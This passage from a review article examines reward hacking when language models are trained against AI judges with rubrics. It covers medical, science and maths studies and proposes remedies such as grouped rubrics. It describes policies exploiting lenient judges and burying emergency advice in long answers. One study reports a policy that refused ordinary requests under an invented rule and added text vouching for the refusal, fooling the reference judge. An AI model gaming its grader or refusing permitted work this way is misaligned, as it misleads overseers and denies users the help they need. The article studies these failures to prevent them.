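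Gains on single answers may also not carry over to conversations. *CulFiT* (2025) trained models on detailed critiques of cultural answers in several languages. In its own tests, scores fell when the critiques were left out. When Zheng and colleagues applied the method to the Llama policy, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all seven measures of consistency in long conversations in users' own languages.

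Average scores can hide losses for individual countries too. *ACE-Align* (2026) compared training methods by how well the model matched cultural values in 14 countries. GRPO raised the average score from 81.3 to 83.9, while Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method that GRPO simplifies, lowered it to 80.4. Under GRPO, Ethiopia's score rose by almost 11 points and Mexico's fell by more than 2.

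## How does a policy exploit the mistakes of an AI judge?

Most of the cultural training runs didn't track the judge's score against a more trusted one, so they can't show whether a policy was exploiting its judge. Researchers who train models on medical and scientific questions have made that comparison. Rubrics in these fields mostly list facts, and a stronger model can check fairly well whether an answer states them.

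### One judge for training, three for checking

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The four main runs differed only in field and judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap to run, and the strong judge was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which was much more expensive. A panel of three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria,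 and the strong judge on 92% of both.

A policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what was new. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

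Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the judge has newly credited the criterion and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three panel members reject the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 1, but they split on the other with weight 1. The rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. A criterion that splits the panel doesn't count as rejected, which makes the measure conservative.

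With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned better grades from the panel but exploited the weak judge just as much. Their rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

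The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at exploitation. When real improvements become scarce, undeserved credits make up a larger share of new credits, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. The other scores help interpret the rate. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and was 0.36 at step 450, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. By these measures, training with the weak judge kept the policy from improving further and reversed a little of its gain, but the policy still ended better than it began. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once,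 so part of the small decline could be chance.

The panel's members are also models, and they scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1 on a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded. The strong judge did equally well. The weak judge scored only 4 to 6 points lower than the strong judge but gave about seven times as many undeserved credits during training. A judge's average accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of how far a policy can exploit it.

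*Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, reports a steeper decline in science. Its training judge was also GPT-4o-mini, and a single stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, provided the reference score at 20 times the price. By step 600 the reference score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. The paper argues that a fixed bias in a judge would only shift its scores by a constant amount, and could not make the reference score fall while the training judge's score rises. It also suggests that the damage spreads because criteria such as "well-organized" recur in many rubrics. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn the point on all of them, whatever the summary contains. Both papers used the same weak judge and the same rubric collection, so they don't show that every cheap judge fails this badly.

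### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 undeserved credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. Under one criterion in the medical rubrics, an answer earns a point for stating that in pregnancy plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood. The table shows invented answers that could earn this point without deserving it.

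| Error | Share of cases | Answer that a lenient judge might credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| Merely implies the content | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy and often harmless." |
| Matches only the topic | 29.4% | "The blood changes in several ways during pregnancy." |

The first answer omits the dilution, the second leaves the judge to supply the cause, and the third makes no specific claim.

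Partial answers earned credit even though the prompt required an answer to meet every part of a criterion. The mix of errors was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Training apparently made the judges' existing kinds of errors more common without adding new ones. However, GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave the subject matter out of its descriptions, which may make errors from different fields look more alike than they are.

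A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes without any intention to deceive. If the judge credits a vague sentence as readily as a precise one, the reward doesn't favor the precise one. The policy can also write the vague sentence when it can't supply the precise fact. A policy that touches on many likely criteria will then tend to outscore one that covers fewer of them precisely.

### A strong judge with a lopsided rubric

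A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

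| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The strong judge was still worth using, because with the weak judge overall quality fell more than twice as much in medicine and about five times as much in science.

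The probable cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Rubrics are lopsided because an expert can write down the facts that belong in an answer but can't foresee every way to be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of criteria the policy met for what to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain in safety disclaimers, while its score on the criteria for truth and for what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

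Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. In medicine, they became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Longer answers met more of the criteria that reward content, but they also contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false had practically no correlation with meeting more of these criteria, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The extra mistakes may still be serious for a patient, since one wrong claim about a dose can matter more than ten correct ones about something else.

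However, the prompt for the judges without a rubric put the style that the policy had learned at a disadvantage. It asked them to rate conciseness, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. These instructions are sensible, but they mean that the preference for the original model depends partly on how much one values brevity. The policy's lower rating for factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

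The gap was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's better balanced rubrics, but this can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them. The team also didn't retrain the policy with more criteria that penalize errors, so the evidence that lopsided rubrics lead to worse answers is only correlational. Adding up the criteria may also contribute to worse answers, because points for meeting some criteria can offset failures on others.

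### Planting a known bias

In these runs the judges' biases were unknown and tangled together. Wang and colleagues, whose definition of hacking compares the direction of bias and quality, built an environment called CHERRL to avoid this problem. It adds one known bias to an ordinary judge's score:

J_biased = J_clean + α · b

J_clean is the ordinary score, between 0 and 1. The variable b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus for that feature. With α at its main setting of 0.5, a poor answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.4 earns as much as an excellent answer without the feature and a clean score of 0.9. The policy is trained only on the combined reward, while the researchers can track both parts.

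They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on HealthBench and the instruction-following task set VerInstruct. In each run, they planted one of four biases: toward particular words, a warm tone with polite or reassuring closings, self-praise, or a rigid format such as exactly three sections. The favored words included "empower" on VerInstruct and the closing phrase "feel free" on HealthBench.

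The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the point where the average gap between the two scores passed one threshold and the share of the highest-scoring answers with the feature passed another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The gap equals α times the share of all answers with the feature, so the onset falls roughly where a fifth of all answers have it. This definition doesn't require quality to have fallen.

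| Task | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none seen | not given |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | none seen | not given |

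The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no association. Suppose 10 of 50 good answers contain self-praise, which gives odds of 10 to 40, or 0.25. If 25 of 75 weak answers contain it, their odds are 25 to 50, or 0.5, and the odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how training assigns credit. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a friendly closing that often appears in good answers becomes more common along with them, and soon many answers receive the bonus. Self-praise took much longer to spread because it appeared more often in weak answers, whose low clean scores offset the bonus.

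The six runs fit this account fairly well, but they mainly show that policies are slow to find biases that accompany bad answers, because even the highest ratios, 1.02 and 1.09, indicate almost no association. Runs with other bonus sizes fit the account less well. With α at 1.0, the policy found the HealthBench word bias at step 70 and the VerInstruct format bias at step 262, although the word bias had the lower ratio (0.87 against 0.95). The order was the same with α at 0.3. Differences between the two tasks may explain this, but if so, the odds ratio alone doesn't predict when hacking starts.

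In the two settings without hacking, the favored behavior is unusual for the task. Few instruction-following answers end with a blessing, and few medical answers need a rigid structure. Wang and colleagues think the policy would have needed far more training to come across the bonus, but they didn't extend the runs to check.

After the policy has found a habit, the habit seems to spread more slowly if it is harder to produce. When asked to, the untrained model included the favored words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but it produced the required format in only 66% of attempts. During training, the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus, whereas the word bias on HealthBench grew from 20% to 60% in at most 30 steps.

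The damage also varied. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. The final score was only 44.4 with the planted word bias, 43.2 with the tone bias and 36.1 with self-praise. Only self-praise left the model worse than it started, so only self-praise meets Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition. Evaluation by a second model didn't always reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares answers in pairs, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored higher (10.5) than the one trained with the clean judge (8.5).

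### Which flaw a policy finds first

CHERRL always pays for its planted feature, but a real judge accepts some bad answers often and others rarely. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with the correct result. Even with the answer key in front of them, some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. The researchers predicted which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit from a single number, the pattern's exposure:

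exposure = 256 · p · FPR

Here 256 is the number of answers sampled at each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. If a pattern appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 3.1, meaning it earns about three undeserved rewards per step. If a pattern appears in 0.2% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is 0.5.

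The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs. Overall accuracy was again misleading about how easily a judge could be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (0.979) was exploited in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the relevant patterns more often.

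All 12 cases involved hard prompts. In this set-up, an answer gets an advantage of +2.47 if it is the only one in a group of eight that the judge accepts, but only +0.54 if the judge accepts six. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the most influence on training when the policy rarely answers the prompt correctly.

The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of nearly 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. Policies without this fine-tuning exploited nothing in 300 steps. The results therefore show how exposure works once a pattern is common enough, but not that a small model would usually find these flaws unaided. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

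Exposure could also explain the CHERRL results. The two biases that the policy never exploited may have had almost no exposure, and those it found early may have been common from the start. The odds ratio can't show whether this explanation is right because it leaves out how common a feature is.

### Outputs that deceive the checking judge too

All these comparisons assume that the reference judge can detect what the training judge misses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it couldn't. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues had used as their strong training judge. It rated answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team used its ratings to train smaller judges, which then rewarded three policies. Some of these smaller judges gave a rating immediately,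 while others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, imitating the reference judge's.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received high ratings from that judge while its ratings from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the reference judge prevented it. With reasoning judges, both ratings kept rising, and the reference rating began to climb quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. Judged by these two ratings alone, the training would have looked successful.

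When the team read about 100 outputs from the policy based on Llama 3.1, they found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text vouching for the refusal. For example, the reference judge gave top marks to a refusal to write a short essay about good habits. The team had already used the judge's prompt to warn it about manipulative outputs, and adding warnings aimed at this strategy didn't help.

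The trick also worked on a judge that played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a standard one, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the effect depends on the starting model.

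Agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers didn't predict which policy would learn to deceive it. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878 with the reference, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion reached 0.859, yet only the policy trained with the smaller judge learned to deceive the reference. When the team trained reasoning judges without showing them the reference judge's reasoning, the policies went back to ordinary hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to that reasoning makes a judge more effective. It may also pass on the reference judge's blind spots, so that the same answers deceive both. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. GPT-4.1's mistakes show that the weakness wasn't confined to the reference model and its imitators. But GPT-4.1 and the reference model both come from OpenAI, so it's unclear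 how well the trick would work on other developers' judges.

A second model is a useful check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 5% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept about one bad answer in 8,000. If they all make the same mistakes, they accept one in 20, and training a policy against any of them can make those answers common.

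The exploitation rate misses answers that deceive both the training judge and the whole panel, because it counts them as real improvements. The low rates with the strong judge are therefore lower bounds. Adding judges from several developers reduces this risk, but Mahmoud and colleagues found their largest problem by asking the same three models a different question, without the rubric, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found theirs by reading the outputs.

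### What should carry over to cultural criteria

None of these studies trained a policy on cultural criteria. The three kinds of undeserved credit should occur there too, because they concern how a judge reads a text and hardly changed between medicine and science. Suppose a rubric for the farewell requires an answer to recommend both opening the gift in front of everyone and thanking the group. A lenient judge might credit an answer that mentions only the thanks, one that suggests "sharing the moment" without saying how, or one that only explains that gifts matter in German offices.

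Rubrics that cover an answer's possible merits better than its possible faults are also likely to cause trouble. It is easy to reward an answer for mentioning local customs, but hard to list every way it could stereotype or patronize people. A policy trained on such a rubric would probably mention customs nobody had asked about and get some of them wrong. CRISP's scale is less vulnerable because it rates the recommended action and gives no points for mentioning customs.

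A judge of cultural appropriateness could plausibly have biases like the planted ones, such as favoring answers that name the country, sound warm or claim to respect local traditions. The first two features are already common in answers about etiquette, so a judge that overrated them would have many chances to reward them. One could test this prediction by measuring how often a policy's answers have these features and how often the judge rewards them in answers that get the custom wrong. The problem may be worst for obscure customs, because undeserved rewards have the most influence on prompts where most answers fail.

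Language adds a difficulty that the studies of medicine, science and mathematics did not examine. Shan and Shao point out that a criterion such as "respectfulness" depends on the relationship between the speakers and, in Japanese and Korean, on which honorific forms they choose. They also cite evidence that judges are inconsistent across languages, with a kappa of only about 0.3. A judge that is hard to exploit in English may therefore be easy to exploit in another language.

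The deceptive refusals don't depend on the subject of the request, so they would probably work on cultural questions too, although Liu, Yu and colleagues tested only general instructions. It is less certain that a panel of models could serve as the reference for cultural questions. Medical experts could confirm many of the panel's grades, but several models may have learned the same mistaken custom from the same English-language descriptions. If all of them had wrongly learned that Germans open farewell gifts in private, they would approve that advice, and the exploitation rate would count it as progress.

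## Can easy criteria make up for a missed essential one?

Mahmoud and colleagues traced their medical policy's long, error-prone answers to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points instead to the weighted sum of rubric scores, which lets a policy omit the one piece of advice a patient needs and make up the points on other criteria. To test this, the researchers trained models on the same medical criteria and changed only how the scores were combined.

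### Higher coverage, worse advice

The team trained the main policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty. The reward was again the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the policy's HealthBench answers in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each question, the figure papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which practicing physicians wrote and the team kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it clearly states an emergency referral.

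Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For a model with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The team repeated the smaller model's runs, testing it every 50 steps, and found that appropriateness dropped 20 points in the first 50 steps and another 12 in the remaining 250.

After training, the policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times their previous length. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. A judge that checks only whether the advice is there will give full credit, but a frightened reader may never get that far. The policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy that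 it distracts the user from seeking care.

Two judges that compared answers without seeing any rubric also preferred the untrained model. Among pairs where the judge had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. No physicians graded these answers. On an older set of answers that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure). Agreement between physicians is a modest standard, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) puts their rate of disagreement in these data at 22.5%.

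### Equal points for unequal difficulty

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and wᵢ the weight of that criterion. With a weighted sum, the expected reward is

E[R] = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

If a model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet a criterion, its expected score rises by a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight, however hard the improvement was. Correctly judging how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, but such a model can add a reminder to drink enough water to almost any answer. If both criteria carry the same weight, adding the reminder is the easier way to raise the score.

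Real rubrics spread their points across many criteria. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and describing whiplash as a common injury earns 7.

This argument is about what the reward favors, and it doesn't prove that a model will learn to exploit the easy criteria during training. But the team could test its prediction before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

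| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

An answer that loses its key advice and gains one medical term scores about 6 points higher if the two effects are additive. Deleting the advice changes the score no more than a harmless paraphrase does, so its effect is practically zero. This may be partly because the untrained model's answers often already failed the relevant criteria and had no points to lose.

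In a related test, adding correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the medical reward by 22.7 points. The summed reward therefore increases even more for real elaboration than for empty mentions, which fits the length of the trained policy's answers.

### Length, the judge, the KL penalty and the data

Length is the obvious suspect, and some evaluations already deduct points for it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment as

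adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where s is the original score between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. On HealthBench Hard, c is 0.0000784, so each extra 1,000 characters costs almost 8 points out of 100. To see whether length explained the loss, the *Scoring Higher* team halved the maximum length during training. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely moved, from 26.0 to 27.1. A policy trained with the team's own remedy scored 36.8 with longer answers than these. The shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, however, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at the original length.

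Appropriateness fell under each judge, but by different amounts. It fell by only 8 points when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, and from 33.7 to 14.4 when scored by GPT-5.6-luna. The share of physician criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. Some of the 28-point loss may therefore come from the policy learning to satisfy Doubao's models, the judge exploitation described earlier, rather than from compensation between criteria.

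A KL penalty helped only when it stopped most of the learning. At a coefficient of 0.01, appropriateness was 27.9 and over three quarters of the coverage gain was lost. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, close to the untrained model's.

To check the training data, the team fine-tuned the same model on example answers released with the rubrics, each the highest-scoring of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so neither the questions nor the rubrics are harmful in themselves. Choosing the best of six answers by rubric score also optimizes for that score far less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do. Fine-tuning produced higher appropriateness than any reward the team tried, and coverage about as high as the best of them. But accuracy fell by 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the larger model lost 12 points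 on GPQA.

The team also tried to improve the weights by tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing the points for formatting and duplicates, and deducting points for needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights.

### Criteria that have to hold together

The team's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the steps of a medical consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise. For group k,

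Sₖ = Πᵢ qᵢ, Wₖ = Σᵢ |wᵢ|, R = Σₖ WₖSₖ / Σₖ Wₖ

where the product and the first sum run over the criteria in the group. A language model forms the groups once, before training, and rewrites each as a short paragraph. The paragraph ends in a failure clause, which names something that voids the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge reads the paragraph and returns a single verdict for the group.

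An invented rubric for the car accident has two groups of criteria. The urgency group gives 10 points for telling the person to go to an emergency department and 6 for listing warning signs. The information group gives 8 points for explaining likely causes and 6 for describing the tests to expect. The urgency group's failure clause applies if the answer buries the urgent advice. The table shows the reward for three answers.

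| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | Grouped, with failure clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent advice first, then warning signs, nothing else | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Everything except the urgent advice | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Everything, but the urgent advice comes last | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The sum ranks the short, useful answer last. Grouping moves it above the answer that omits the urgent advice, and the failure clause moves it above the answer that buries that advice.

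Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. If the criteria are independent, the gain from making criterion i more likely is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ W) · Πⱼ pⱼ

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. If the policy meets two other criteria with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, a third is worth only 10% of the group's points. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the third is worth 81%. The reward therefore favors finishing a nearly complete group over collecting easy points from several incomplete ones.

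The team repeated the edits with the new rewards. When the original criteria were grouped, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 7.3. Under ProRubric, a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. Deleting advice from a group that already fails doesn't lower the reward, so this reward may not discourage the policy from omitting the key advice until the policy can complete the group.

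The results after training the smaller model were as follows:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
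| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. This is the best evidence that easy criteria were making up for missed essential ones, because the wording of the criteria, the training judge and the questions all stayed the same. But the all-or-nothing rule was not needed. Partial credit for each group did about as well, and so did a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10. None of these rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. When all the criteria were put in a single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers had the same reward for every answer, which left GRPO nothing to learn from in those sets.

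ProRubric still left the policy well below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because the reward adds up the groups, so one group can make up for another. In ProRubric's actual version of the car accident rubric, recognizing the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points and discussing possible causes is worth 118. An answer that fails the first group can still earn 75% of the reward. The policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, and judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether it had improved on the untrained model. Combining ProRubric with a KL coefficient of 0.01 gave a better compromise, with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5.

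Stricter rules for dependent criteria can backfire. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied rewards in which some criteria make sense only if others hold, as when an answer earns credit for using evidence although its facts are wrong. They compared a sum with a hard gate, which removes the dependent points entirely, and a soft one, which reduces them according to how likely it is that the condition holds:

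adjusted score = p · (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q is the estimated probability that the condition holds, and λ is the share of credit that is kept if it doesn't. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the criterion scores 0.54. On 500 HealthBench questions, the sum reached 56.7, the hard gate 54.6 and the soft gate 62.9. A likely reason for the hard gate's lower score is that one mistaken verdict removes every point that depends on it.

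Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, nevertheless set the whole reward to zero when an answer to a question about an image failed one essential criterion. Their models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models rewarded only for correct final answers, but the method included several other changes. It also checked many criteria with fixed rules instead of a judge's opinion, which makes it safer to zero the reward for a single failure.

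### Is something missing from the rubric?

Regrouping recovers a third of the loss, and gaps in the rubric are a plausible explanation for the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports this explanation. The team added one criterion to every checklist, requiring that the answer address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping did. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Together, regrouping and the added criterion recovered about 60% of the loss without reducing coverage.

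This added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so it partly trains the policy for the test. It also made up an unusually large share of the total weight, between a sixth and a third. That may be why a similar attempt achieved little. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on medical rubrics and added two general criteria to the sum, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. A judge that saw no rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 4.3% of cases, compared with 3.1% without the added criteria.

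Ryu and colleagues had more success with a reward called FORK, which checks the answer sentence by sentence. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall is the usual coverage of the rubric. The reward is their harmonic mean,

F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

which stays low if either part is low. For example, a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 average 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.32. The judge preferred the FORK-trained model to the untrained one in 68.0% of cases. Its recall was 32.5%, down from 35.7% with the standard reward, and its answers were less than half as long. When the team used the plain average instead, precision rose slightly to 55.3% but recall fell to 26.2%, because high precision now made up for poor coverage. FORK's success thus depended on measuring something the rubrics had missed and on not letting one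 score offset the other.

It is also hard to make up for a missing penalty by relying on the judge. *RubricRobustness* tested two widely used grading systems by damaging answers they had already scored. The systems reliably lowered the score when the meaning of statements was reversed, but often did not when irrelevant filler was added.

### Where the weighted sum did less harm

*Scoring Higher* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare these fields, it had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade answers on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition. The table shows how this score changed with the weighted sum, and how often judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy when they had a clear preference.

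| Field | Change in appropriateness | Trained policy preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Trained policy preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 34% | 6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 100% | 99% |

In writing and dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model. In science they disagreed almost completely, apparently because DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the more complete answers despite their length and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

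The team attributes this to differences in what the rubrics reward for little effort. Naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but didn't help in science, where criteria often require a derivation. Adding unrequested material raised the reward substantially in every field, including by 18.9 points in writing, where appropriateness improved. An incentive to add material therefore doesn't by itself predict harm, and the team doesn't explain why writing benefited. The science rubrics also had about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the effect of the field can't be separated from that of the rubric's structure.

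In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. A developer who groups a rubric's criteria may therefore also have to rewrite them.

### A grouped rubric for the farewell gift

With a question about a farewell gift, as with a medical consultation, a single decision largely determines whether the advice is useful. The following rubric is an illustration, and no published experiment has trained a model on it.

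| Group | The answer must | The group fails if the answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the gift | Advise opening it in front of everyone (4) and thanking the group (2) | Puts the advice after a long introduction to German etiquette | 6 |
| Keeping the gift | State the firm's value limit (3) and say whom to ask in case of doubt (1) | Invents a rule | 4 |
| Fit to the situation | Use the details the employee gave (1) and suggest natural wording (1) | Claims that all Germans behave alike | 2 |

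Suppose an answer gets everything right except that it recommends opening the gift later, in private. A weighted sum gives it 8 of 12 points, and the grouped rubric gives it 6. If the developer thinks 6 is still too high, the rubric could award points for the other two groups only when the answer passes the first. But then an answer that is right about the custom would get no points if the judge mistakenly marked it wrong.

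With grouping, an answer also loses more points when the rubric is wrong. If 40 of 100 Germans would rather wait to open the gift, an answer that suits them loses the points for thanking the group as well as those for opening the gift.

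## What have rewards for warmth, personality and user approval done in practice?

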